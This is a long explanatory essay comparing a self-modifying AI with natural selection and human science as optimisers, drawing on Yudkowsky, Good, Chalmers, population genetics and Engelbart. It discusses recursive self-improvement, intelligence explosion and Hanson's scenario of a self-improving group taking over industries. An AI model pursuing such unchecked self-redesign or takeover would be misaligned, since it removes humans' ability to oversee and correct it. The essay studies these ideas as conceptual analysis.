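# Would an AI that can rewrite its own code be a stronger kind of optimiser than evolution or human science?

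## What is being compared, and what would "qualitatively stronger" mean?

Natural selection produced the eye and the kidney, and scientists and engineers produced vaccines and jet engines, all designs that chance alone would almost never produce. Both processes have barely changed the machinery they work through. Selection still acts on random mutations, and a modern physicist thinks with much the same brain as the first farmers had. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an artificial intelligence able to rewrite its own code would substantially change its own machinery, and that its progress would follow a different kind of curve from anything in the history of life or technology.

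Evolution, human scientists and a program that rewrites its own code could each search for an enzyme that works at high temperatures. In a population of bacteria in a hot spring, copying errors occasionally alter the enzyme, and the bacteria with a sturdier version leave more descendants. A research group studies how the enzyme folds, guesses which changes would stiffen it, and tests the guesses in the laboratory. A computer program fits a statistical model to the test results and uses it to propose new variants. It also edits its own model-fitting procedure and keeps the edits that lead to better proposals. All three might find a good enzyme. The program will also have changed the way it searches, whereas the bacteria will still mutate and reproduce as they did before, and the chemists will know more but have the same brains.

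### Optimisers, their products and the protected level

Yudkowsky made his case in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), a blog post from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The post was first titled "Optimization and the Singularity" and appears under its present title in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the exchange. Yudkowsky defines an optimisation process, roughly, as anything that can hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. For example, if the parts of a car were jumbled at random, the result would almost certainly not be a vehicle, not even a cart. For someone who wants to travel, the car is therefore a very improbable object, and a process that makes cars dependably is optimising.

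The improbability is relative to a random draw from the possible designs. Suppose a device has twenty on-off switches and works in only one setting. A random setting succeeds about once in a million tries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so a process that dependably finds the right one within a hundred tries is relying on more than luck. Yudkowsky grants that neither evolution nor people have consistent goals, so the label fits both only approximately. The definition also leaves out time and resources, which matter a good deal in claims that one optimiser is "stronger" than another.

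He then separates two levels. The object level holds the things being improved: organisms, theories, machines, the enzyme. The meta level holds whatever improves them. Before humans appeared, the object level held dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, while the meta level held natural selection and sexual recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes in their offspring. The short recipe "mutate, recombine, reproduce" produced the cat, whose anatomy is far more complicated than the recipe.

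The cat also has a brain, which makes it a minor optimiser, but what it learns is lost when it dies, so its discoveries don't accumulate. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither could work out how to build what the other builds, because their designs came from natural selection rather than from their own brains. Human brains, by contrast, can design a very wide range of things, and language and writing let the results accumulate.

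A protected level is a part of the meta level that the process does not alter. Yudkowsky takes the analogy from programming, where an interpreter runs other programs and those programs normally leave it unchanged. Likewise, evolution changes genes without changing how selection works, and science changes theories without changing how the brain works. Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the brain rewires itself whenever a person learns something. He answered that the connections change but the rules for changing them stay constant.

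Even an AI that could rewrite itself down to machine code would have a fixed layer beneath it, because it would still have to run on some hardware and obey the laws of physics. Yudkowsky accepts this but claims that this layer would do none of the optimising, whereas the human brain does a great deal of it and makes its own mistakes regardless of education.

### The 2008 argument

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

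1. Evolution and science improve their products, and each improvement opens the way to others. The products can therefore improve at an accelerating pace even while the optimiser stays the same.
2. The products rarely improve the optimiser. Cells, DNA and sex changed how selection works, and writing and science changed how people think. Each of these began a new and faster epoch, but there have been few of them, and Yudkowsky considers them slight beside the complexity of a cat or a human brain.
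3. An AI that fully understood its own code, and could redesign all of it, would have no protected level doing the optimising. Any improvement it found could go into the search for the next one.
4. Its progress over time would therefore take a different shape, even if a given amount of optimising effort bought as much improvement as it always had.

The last step depends on the difference between two graphs. One plots optimising effort against the improvement it produces, and the other plots improvement against time. As long as the optimiser is constant, effort arrives at a steady rate and the two graphs look alike. They diverge once the results start to increase the effort. Yudkowsky says that anyone who extends past growth rates into an era of self-redesigning AI is "drawing the wrong graph". Hanson, who did extrapolate from past growth, disputed that changes to the optimiser deserve this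 special treatment.

Yudkowsky himself set substantial limits on the claim. "If the AI is weak, it does nothing," he writes, because it cannot improve itself significantly, any more than a chimpanzee could redesign its own brain. An AI that is allowed to edit its own code therefore gains little unless it can edit it well, and the essay gives no way to tell in advance how competent it must be. The original post also considered a halfway case, a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. Yudkowsky expected these to speed up economic growth without changing its basic pattern, since they would change the protected level only slightly.

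He also describes the whole case as "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. That caution applies to his answer to the objection that each equal step of improvement might need exponentially more rewriting than the last. He replies that natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on the human lineage and does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step. This evidence comes from one lineage under one kind of search, so applying it to software requires a further analogy, that the two searches get harder in similar ways. Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the size of the returns as an open problem, with scenarios ranging from an "intelligence fizzle", in which reinvested effort soon yields almost nothing, to an explosion.

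### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that such a machine could design still better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

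Good's argument compares design ability. The machine is a better designer than its makers, and its successor is a better designer than it is. The argument doesn't require a machine to edit itself, and protected levels play no part in it. Yudkowsky's argument adds a claim about structure, which is meant to explain why the feedback would be new and not just more of the familiar technological progress.

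Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning as premises and identified the proportionality thesis as the crucial one. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He saw several ways this could fail. There may be a ceiling on intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5, with the gain halving each time. The gains would then never stop, but the total would level off at about 21 per cent above the starting point.

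### Self-modification without recursion

Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, its weights (the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns), its training procedure or the software around it. People often confuse it with recursive self-improvement, which is narrower because it also requires that earlier changes make the system better at finding later ones.

An optimising compiler shows the difference. A compiler translates human-written code into instructions for a machine, and an optimising compiler also makes the translated program run faster without changing what it computes. Programmers can write such a compiler in the language it translates and run it on itself to produce a faster compiler. Running the faster compiler on the same source code produces the same output again, because it applies the same optimisations, only more quickly, so the self-improvement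 stops after one round.

Yudkowsky noticed an exception, a compiler that never has time to try all the optimisations it knows, so that a faster version gets through more of them. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster and each later gain is a fifth of the one before, the second pass brings the total to 24 per cent and the third to 24.8, with a limit at 25. This is strictly speaking recursive, since each gain helps to find the next, but the effect is weak. Recursion comes in degrees, and we can't predict much about how far a system will get just from knowing that it improves its own improver.

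In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky compares the ordinary self-optimising compiler to a man who buys one bond and spends the interest. His income goes up once. To get compound growth, he would have to keep reinvesting the interest. Yudkowsky also suggests testing a system by giving it a windfall and seeing whether its rate of improvement rises. He tried this as a thought experiment on the chip maker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design better chips. He guessed that machines from ten years in the future would cut the doubling time of computing power from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen. That would mean better chips do speed up chip design, but only slightly. He admitted that he was outside the industry, and a commenter objected that engineers could not design or simulate modern chips without modern computers.

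*When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2026, instead reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." Autonomy and feedback are separate. A laboratory could have strong feedback, with each model making its staff much better at building the next, while people still make the main decisions. An AI could also build its successor unaided without the successor being any better at research.

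### Three meanings of "qualitatively stronger"

The phrase could refer to the structure of the optimiser, to its reach, or to the law by which it grows.

On the most literal reading of Yudkowsky's essay, a self-redesigning AI differs in kind because of its structure, since it can change every part of itself that does the optimising. In principle, one can check this by listing the parts that do the searching and seeing which of them the system can change. But a different structure does not necessarily make a better optimiser. A program that overwrites its own lines at random can also change every part of itself, and it will soon crash.

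Reach concerns which designs a process can find at all. Comparing reach requires a limit on time or resources, because random search would eventually find any design in a finite space. Within such a limit, processes can still differ greatly. No lineage of animals has evolved a jet engine, and a beaver will not invent a hive. Yudkowsky makes the same point about minds when he says that a chimpanzee cannot do in 100 years what a human does in 95. More time does not close such a gap. Human science has already found many designs that natural selection has not, and it did so without redesigning the human brain, so greater reach does not depend on full self-modification. It is a further question whether self-modification would lead to designs that people could not find with good tools and enough patience.

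The growth law describes how capability rises over time. An optimiser that runs ten times faster than an otherwise identical one follows the same curve in a tenth of the time, so the two differ only in speed. For the law to differ, the rate of improvement has to depend on past improvement in a new way, for instance so that each doubling of capability takes less time than the last.

Speed can change the growth law if it feeds back on itself. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which human-level AIs design the processors on which they run. If processor speed doubles with every two years of the designers' own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Physical limits would cut the series short, but the growth law would still have changed without the designers becoming any cleverer.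 They might find nothing that slower designers would not eventually have found. Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, so a new growth law does not prove greater reach.

Accelerating results also do not prove a new growth law. A constant optimiser can produce them because old inventions make new ones easier, as Yudkowsky accepts in the first step of his argument. To show that a self-modifying system was doing more than this, we would need evidence that its changes to itself had made its search more productive.

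## How does natural selection search, and has it ever improved its own search?

Natural selection repeats a cycle of variation, selection and inheritance. Among the bacteria in the hot spring, copying errors, or mutations, supply the variation, and cells with a sturdier enzyme pass it on to more descendants. If the mutant type eventually replaces the old one, biologists say the mutation has fixed, and later mutations build on it.

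Even a useful mutation usually disappears early on, because a single cell can easily die by bad luck. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) analyses a model in which a mutation that raises fitness, the expected rate of reproduction, by 1 per cent has only about a 1 in 100 chance of surviving this stage.

Natural selection has no foresight. An engineer can leave an engine half-built for a year, but an organism with a half-finished adaptation has to survive and reproduce in the meantime. Selection also can't reject a change because it will cause trouble later. *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*, a 2025 study, describes an experiment on bacteria with different single mutations in one gene, each of which protects against the antibiotic streptomycin. When exposed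 to related drugs, some of the mutants readily evolved further resistance, while others produced no resistant descendants. Either kind of mutation could spread through a population exposed only to streptomycin.

### How much selection can achieve per generation

In 1957 J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, estimated a speed limit on natural selection from the number of deaths it requires. Suppose the environment changes and a previously rare gene variant becomes the better one. For it to take over, carriers of the old variant must die or fail to reproduce more often than carriers of the new one. Haldane found that the total number of these extra deaths hardly depends on the strength of selection, unless selection is very intense, because stronger selection removes more individuals per generation but for fewer generations. For organisms with one copy of each gene, the total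 is roughly N ln(1/p), where N is the population size and p is the variant's starting frequency. If the variant starts at one in a million, that total is about 14 times the population.

Haldane took 30 times the population size as a typical figure, across different kinds of inheritance, for the total deaths from selection needed for one gene variant to replace another. If a population can sustain the loss of about a tenth of each generation to selection, one substitution takes 30/0.1 = 300 generations.

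The figure of 300 generations is a rough guide to one situation, in which the environment has turned against the old variant. The geneticist Joseph Felsenstein showed that a favourable mutation in an unchanged environment imposes no such cost, and that a population facing too high a cost goes extinct rather than just evolving more slowly. Darlington compared six hypothetical cases and concluded that Haldane had overestimated the cost, for instance where selection is strong and substitutions are rapid. He still thought the costs were heavy enough that complex organisms in changing environments never finish adapting.

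A different approach measures in bits what selection adds to the genome. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare the genomes that evolve under selection with those that mutation and chance alone would produce. Selection contributes two bits if it determines which of the four DNA letters occupies a site. On the same scale, the device with twenty on-off switches needs twenty bits.

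In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a simple model of natural selection with and without recombination. Each genome is a string of G bits, each bit has a good and a bad setting, and fitness is the number of good bits. Without recombination, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination, it can gain on the order of √G, because the gain depends on how much genomes vary in fitness. For G = 10⁸, the number of good bits in random genomes has a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000, so selecting the better half raises the average by thousands of bits. Recombination then recreates much of this variation, while without it selection soon uses the variation up.

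A genome of G = 10⁸ bits that starts out half right has 50 million bits to correct. At one bit per generation, this takes 50 million generations. At √G = 10,000 bits per generation, it would take 5,000, although the real rate falls as the genome nears perfection. MacKay's rate can be so much higher than Haldane's because each death in MacKay's model selects against thousands of bad bits at once, while Haldane's calculation attributes the deaths to one substitution.

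MacKay's result requires fitness to be additive, meaning that each bit helps or harms by the same amount whatever the other bits are. But real genes interact. If a variant helps only when another is present, shuffling will often separate the two, and the √G rate no longer follows.

Yudkowsky encountered the importance of recombination in his own work. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he repeated an argument that if two parents have sixteen children and two survive, selection can supply at most three bits per generation, since it picks one in eight. In an addendum, he concedes that a simulated sexual population failed to match his result. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of genetic information a population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If this is generally true, it would allow the whole human genome to be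 meaningful.

Hledík and colleagues derive a more general limit, which doesn't require MacKay's assumption that fitness is additive. It equals the number of individuals that selection samples in each generation, multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies among them. The limit therefore rises with population size, and it is one bit per generation only in particular models. They also find that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on many places in the genome.

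### When one mutation is useless without another

Some adaptations need two changes that bring no benefit separately, such as a new signalling molecule and a receptor that fits it. Suppose each of the two mutations occurs once in 10⁸ births and the population has a million births per generation. Each will then appear about once every 100 generations. Both will appear in the same newborn about once every 10¹⁰ generations, which seems too rare for even simple two-part adaptations to evolve.

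That calculation is correct only if the first mutation prevents its carrier from reproducing. If the carrier does reproduce, its descendants can pick up the second mutation later. Biologists call a stretch of less fit intermediates a fitness valley, and a stretch of equally fit ones a plateau.

Weissman and colleagues worked out how long an asexual population takes to cross a fitness valley. Suppose the first of two mutations is harmless and the pair raises fitness by 1 per cent. Most lineages that start with the first mutation die out within a few generations. About one in 100,000 lasts for about 100,000 generations and grows to about 100,000 individuals. That gives it about 10¹⁰ births, enough for the second mutation to occur 100 times and for one of the double mutants to avoid dying out by chance. A first mutation arises every 100 generations, and one in 100,000 succeeds, so the expected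 wait is ten million generations.

The table applies their formulas to this example, where N is the number of births per generation, μ is the mutation rate, s is the final advantage and δ is the disadvantage of the intermediate. Each figure is the wait for a useful type that goes on to spread, so the single mutation takes 10,000 generations rather than 100.

| Route | Expected wait | Generations |
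|---|---|---|
| One mutation, useful on its own | 1/(Nμs) | 10⁴ |
| Two mutations in a single birth | 1/(Nμ²s) | 10¹² |
| Two in turn, harmless intermediate | 1/(Nμ√(μs)) | 10⁷ |
| Two in turn, intermediate 0.1% less fit | δ/(Nμ²s) | 10⁹ |
| Two in turn, intermediate 1% less fit | δ/(Nμ²s) | 10¹⁰ |

If the first mutation is harmless on its own, the pair therefore arises 100,000 times sooner than if both mutations had to occur at once. For bacteria that divide once an hour, the wait drops from over 100 million years to roughly 1,100 years. Requiring a third mutation would make the wait only about 30 times as long if both intermediates were harmless, but only in populations well above three million.

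The model covers one path through one fitness valley, and Weissman and colleagues note that very little is known about which landscapes are typical in nature. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, studied populations that could either cross a valley or take an immediate gain that leads to a dead end. They found that medium-sized populations are the most likely to take the immediate gain, while smaller and larger ones cross the valley more often. Selection can therefore reach designs that need several changes, but the intermediate forms have to be viable, and even a 1 per cent handicap makes the wait a thousand times as long.

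### Mutators and the Lenski experiment

Despite these limits, evolution's search process can itself change. An organism's genes influence how often it mutates, because they encode the enzymes that copy and repair its DNA. A mutation that disables a repair enzyme raises the mutation rate across a cell's genome, making the cell a mutator.

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor, and researchers have kept them growing since. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, which reviews the results over 60,000 generations, reports that half of the populations became mutators, meaning that they evolved higher mutation rates.

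Selection produces mutators indirectly. A broken DNA-repair enzyme doesn't make a cell grow faster, and most of the additional mutations are useless or harmful. But the next beneficial mutation is more likely to occur in a mutator than in any one ordinary cell. Bacteria pass on their genomes whole, so the repair defect spreads along with the beneficial mutation, which is called hitchhiking. Hitchhiking works less well in sexual populations, because recombination soon separates the defect from the beneficial mutation.

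The rise in mutations can be abrupt. *Genomic signatures highlight stress-response evasion and translational tuning as key drivers* describes *E. coli* lines adapting to an artificial, fluorine-containing version of an amino acid. Several lines accumulated 17 to 40 mutations each, but two suddenly acquired 175 and 280, most plausibly because they had lost DNA repair.

A mutator produces more mutations, but each one is no more likely to be useful. Harmful mutations increase along with useful ones, and in an asexual population they can build up irreversibly. By the distinctions in the previous section, this is a change in the speed of the search.

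Lenski's populations also produced a well-known example of a rare innovation. Their growth medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported that cells able to do so had appeared in only one of the twelve populations, after about 31,500 generations. When they restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population, ancestors from later generations evolved the ability again more readily than early ones. Mutations that accumulated before the breakthrough had therefore made this particular innovation more likely, but that is not evidence that selection had improved its search in general.

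### Sex and recombination

Sex changed the search more than any mutator did. When two beneficial mutations arise in different asexual bacteria, their lineages compete, and one mutation is usually lost unless it occurs again in the winning lineage. Sexual parents can combine both in one child. In MacKay's model, sex raises the maximum rate at which a population gains information from one bit per generation to the order of 10,000 bits, for a genome of 10⁸ bits.

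Yudkowsky counted sex among the rare exceptions to his claim, but he played down its sophistication. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that a smart programmer would need at most ten minutes to think of ideas such as recombining groups of genes. He may be right about the bare idea, but one simple change produced a ten-thousandfold gain in an idealised model, which suggests that a few changes to an optimiser can matter more than their number or complexity implies.

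Recombination can also slow adaptation. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, modelled adaptations that need two mutations together. Recombination can unite the mutations from different individuals, but it can also break up the pair once it has formed. In their model, the optimal rate of recombination is low and can shorten the wait by up to several orders of magnitude compared with an asexual population. When the rate exceeds roughly the selective advantage of the pair, recombination slows the adaptation. If the single mutants are also substantially less fit than the original type, a large population may effectively never acquire it.

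This makes it hard to explain why sex is so common. Otto and Lenormand (2002) concluded that, in theory, selection often favours high rates of sex and recombination only under quite restrictive conditions. They suggested that many models had failed to explain the prevalence of sex because they assumed infinite, unstructured populations. Genes that promote recombination benefit mainly from the good gene combinations they help to create, but recombination also tends to separate them from those combinations. A change can therefore make the search much more productive for the population while giving the genes that cause it only a weak advantage.

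### Evolvability

A population could also search better if its random mutations were more likely to be useful. Biologists use the term "evolvability" for the capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued in 1996 that evolvability depends on how genetic changes translate into changes in the body. A random change has a fair chance of being an improvement if one mutation can lengthen a leg without deforming the heart, but almost any change will do damage somewhere if every gene affects every organ. They drew partly on experience with evolutionary programs, in which how well mutation and selection worked depended on how the programmer had encoded the designs.

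Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry extended the idea in 2016 by comparing evolution to learning. A neural network strengthens connections that gave good results in training, and can then do well on new cases that resemble the old ones. Similarly, selection can strengthen interactions between genes whose joint effects were useful in past environments. Later mutations then tend to produce variations on body plans that have worked before. This requires no foresight, but it helps only to the extent that future environments resemble past ones.

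It is harder to show that selection favours evolvability for its own sake. Andreas Wagner (2022) calls this indirect or second-order selection and notes that relevant experimental evidence was scarce. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* reports an older result from Lenski's bacteria, in which the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation. This suggests that evolvability can determine which lineages win, but not that selection built a mechanism for producing it.

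Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), came closer to showing that. They worked with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can mutate between a form that overproduces cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of a liquid, and a form that does not. Each lineage had to evolve repeatedly from one form to the other and back. If a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, the experimenters replaced it with a copy of a successful one. They did this for three years with four groups of eight lineages.

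Mutators took over in two of the groups, with overall mutation rates 300 and 350 times as high as before. A third group died out. In the fourth, the overall rate did not change, but mutations of one kind in one gene became about 10,000 times as frequent.

The gene controls cellulose production, and the mutations added or removed copies of a sequence of seven DNA letters. Because cells read DNA in groups of three, seven extra letters scramble everything after them and disable the gene, and removing them restores it. The copying machinery tends to slip on repeated sequences, so a gene that contains the repeat switches on and off far more often than an ordinary gene. Once lineages began to switch this way, extinctions fell from 26 to 10 per cent of transitions.

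Barnett and colleagues also explained why the first steps toward the switch survived. Each mutation produced the form that the cell needed at that moment, so it was useful immediately. Sceptics had argued that a population will probably lose a mutation that helps only future evolution before it becomes useful, but these mutations helped in the present too. A lineage with the first duplication was also about five times as likely to survive the next transition as one with any other mutation. Selection among lineages therefore kept the variants that were easiest to reverse from those that selection among cells had supplied.

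The Max Planck Society, where the work was done, described it in *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) as the first experimental evidence that selection can shape genetic systems to improve their future capacity to evolve. The foresight is only apparent, because the bacteria had already met the same two demands dozens of times. Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" and think that such strict selection on lineages is limited in nature. But they see a natural counterpart in disease-causing bacteria, which must repeatedly evade a host's immune system and carry many similar mutation-prone sequences.

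Simulations suggest that whether evolution improves its own search depends a good deal on circumstances. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, found that self-copying computer programs in changing environments could evolve both higher mutation rates and a greater share of useful mutations. But *The variability of evolvability*, a simulation study from December 2025, found that whether and how evolvability increased differed greatly between fitness landscapes and could not be predicted from the pattern of environmental change alone.

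### How far selection has changed itself

Strictly speaking, evolution does change its own machinery. Organisms have evolved different mutation rates, sexual recombination and, in at least one laboratory, a gene that mutates in a useful way. These changes all affect how variants arise. Selection, in which some variants outreproduce others, remains as blind as before, and evolution still has to find any change to its search by the same trial and error.

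Selection improves its own search slowly because a cell's growth rate affects its success within hours, while a difference in evolvability matters only when lineages face a new demand and some fail to meet it. It takes many such episodes for lineages that search better to reliably outlast those that were only lucky. Barnett's experiment took about 40 forced transitions to produce the ancestor of the final lineages, even though the experimenters removed every lineage that failed.

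The bacteria showed a small amount of recursion. Each additional repeat made slipping more frequent, which made further repeats more likely, so the mutation rate could in principle have accelerated itself. In the main experiment this acceleration never got far, because lineages kept falling back to a single copy. Their populations were large enough to produce the required mutants without an extreme mutation rate. When Barnett and colleagues made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every day, some lineages reached sixteen additional copies within ten transitions.

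Faster switching had one wider benefit. Of the transitions that used the repeat during one phase of the cycle, 21 per cent carried additional mutations elsewhere in the genome, compared with 6 per cent of the others, and at least some of these mutations were beneficial. This is probably because cells that switched early had more time to adapt in other ways. The higher rate of slipping was confined to the one gene, and a test sequence elsewhere in the genome showed no significant increase.

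## How does human science improve its own methods, and what stays fixed?

Scientists can reject most designs on paper, whereas natural selection can test a design only by building it, and every intermediate version has to survive. In the example of the two mutations that were useful only together, the pair took ten million generations to appear in a population of a million. A biochemist who wants a signalling molecule and a matching receptor can design both and put them into a cell at the same time. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay draws the same contrast with software, where a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

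Scientists can use a good model to find errors in an experiment. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict an unknown element with a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered the element, gallium, in 1875 and measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure. Lecoq de Boisbaudran purified it, measured again and got 5.9.

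Scientists can also choose the experiment from which they will learn the most. Suppose one of 1,024 DNA fragments makes bacteria resistant to a drug. Testing the fragments one at a time would take about 512 tests on average. If researchers can test many fragments together, they can test half of them, keep whichever half contains the resistance fragment, and repeat. This takes ten tests. Each test yields a full bit of information because its two outcomes are equally likely.

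The results then outlast the people who found them. Scientists can also record what failed in laboratory notebooks that others can read a century later, whereas a genome preserves mostly what survived.

Scientists fall back on trial and error where their models are poor. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the directed evolution of enzymes, in which researchers mutate a gene, keep the variants that work best and repeat. Many laboratories would look for a heat-resistant enzyme this way, but they would still decide what to select for, and they could keep a promising variant in the freezer even if it could not yet compete.

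### Inventions that changed the search

People have repeatedly changed how they do research. Each invention in the table altered a particular step of inquiry.

| Invention | Step it changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Keeping results | Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses for centuries and found that they recur in an 18-year cycle |
| Mathematics | Working out what a theory predicts | In 1705 Edmond Halley calculated that a comet would return around 1758, and it did |
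| Controlled experiment | Isolating a cause | In 1747 James Lind gave six treatments to six pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the pair who ate citrus fruit recovered fastest |
| Statistics | Telling an effect from chance | In the 1920s Ronald Fisher assigned treatments to field plots at random, so that he could calculate how often luck alone would produce a given difference |
| Peer communities | Catching errors | In 1904 Robert Wood secretly removed a prism from René Blondlot's apparatus, and Blondlot went on reporting the "N-rays" that the prism supposedly spread out |
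| Computers | Calculating and simulating | Engineers simulate a chip before they manufacture it |

Scientists sometimes use these methods to repair the methods themselves. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97 per cent of the originals but only 36 per cent of the repeats. One remedy is the registered report, a paper that a journal accepts based on its research plan, before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44 per cent of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

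Science improves its own methods through a weak form of recursion, since better ways of checking research also improve research on methods. The process is slow because people have to accept each change. Lind published his scurvy results in 1753, but the Royal Navy did not issue lemon juice generally until 1795.

### How far methods change the brain

Yudkowsky claims that writing and science barely altered the brain. For example, whoever discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs from evidence, did not automatically start to reason by it. He also suggests that the scientific method can't account for most of science's success, because chimpanzees couldn't be taught to use it.

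The chimpanzees show that the method is useless without something like a human brain. But people had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years without inventing a vaccine, so the brain alone isn't enough either. If discovery depends on both, as the area of a field depends on its length and width, it makes little sense to ask which contributed more. We can still ask how much of the brain the methods change.

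Reading is a good test because writing is only about 5,000 years old, which gave evolution little time to prepare the brain for it. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published brain scans of 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil, some of whom had never learned to read or had learned only as adults. In the readers, including those who had learned late, part of the left visual cortex responded strongly to written words. Learning to read also strengthened the brain's response to speech. José Morais and colleagues had shown in 1979 that adults who could not read struggled to remove the first sound from a spoken word, while people from similar backgrounds who had learned to read as adults could usually do it. Literacy therefore changes how people can think about language, even when they aren't reading.

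The brain area that responds to written words lies in nearly the same place in readers of very different scripts. Dehaene argues that this is because reading takes over tissue that was already good at recognising small shapes. Learning rewires that tissue, but the brain's inherited layout largely determines where the rewiring can happen.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further, arguing in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people inherit some of their ways of thinking through culture, as well as the things they think about. In her view, children learn imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds from other people, much as they learn to read. Some of the evidence comes from the first users of a new sign language in Nicaragua, who had few signs for mental states. As adults they did poorly on tests of whether they could recognise someone else's false belief, and they improved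 after learning such signs. Critics cite experiments in which babies' eye movements seemed to anticipate what a person with a false belief would do, although other laboratories have failed to replicate several of these experiments.

If Heyes is right, Yudkowsky included too much in the protected level, because culture has already rebuilt some of our mental mechanisms. She still assumes a genetic starting point that includes unusually powerful general-purpose learning and memory and a tendency to attend to faces and voices. Nobody designed the mechanisms that culture built from there, and they took many generations to develop.

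### What training has not changed

No method of study has raised the speed limits of neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second and carry signals at no more than about 120 metres per second.

Working memory, which holds the items a person is thinking about at any moment, is less flexible than it looks. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who, with more than 200 hours of practice, went from repeating back seven random digits after one hearing to repeating back 79. He did it by grouping the digits into running times and other numbers that meant something to him. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat back only about six. Practice had given him a better way to encode digits but had not increased his underlying capacity.

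It is harder to say whether the brain's learning rules stay fixed. They change with age, and people can learn to study better. But apart from the crude effects of drugs and sleep, nobody can adjust how strongly experience alters the connections between their neurons. A commenter on *Recursion, Magic*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, when many inventions have widened the range of things that people can improve. The objection to the word is fair, but the two kinds of change differ in practice, because a scientist who invents a better notation must still learn and use it with the same brain as before.

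Each new scientist also has to learn the subject from the beginning and can absorb only so much, even though written records let knowledge accumulate without limit. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams, and argued that they had more to learn before reaching the frontier of their field. In 2010 he reported that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their most notable work had risen by about six years over the twentieth century.

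Specialists can divide the learning between them, but to combine what they know, each has to put it into words and the others have to learn it. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speech conveys about 39 bits per second in all of them, because speakers of faster languages put less information into each syllable.

### Engelbart's tools for making tools

The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to overcome these limits without changing the brain. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) treated a trained person and their artefacts, language and methods as a single system that engineers could redesign. Engelbart argued that people can take only small mental steps, but that good tools and methods break a large problem into steps of the right size. He thought a person's effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited", which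 is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's view.

He planned for each improvement to help his researchers make the next, and called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the programme. He recommended starting with tools for computer programmers, partly because it is easy to check whether a program works, and partly because his researchers would be writing a lot of programs. He also advised pursuing the quickest gains first, so that those gains could help with the rest.

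The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* describes how the study led to a dedicated research centre. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed about a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The ideas spread around the world, but the team never got far ahead of everyone else. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

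Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the reasons in their 2008 debate. Hanson had imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better ones until it can take over most industries. Engelbart never promised such a takeover, but Hanson thought Engelbart's team had come closest to trying it, with the right technology and remarkable foresight. Hanson believed the team failed to take off because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small group of AIs improving themselves should do any better.

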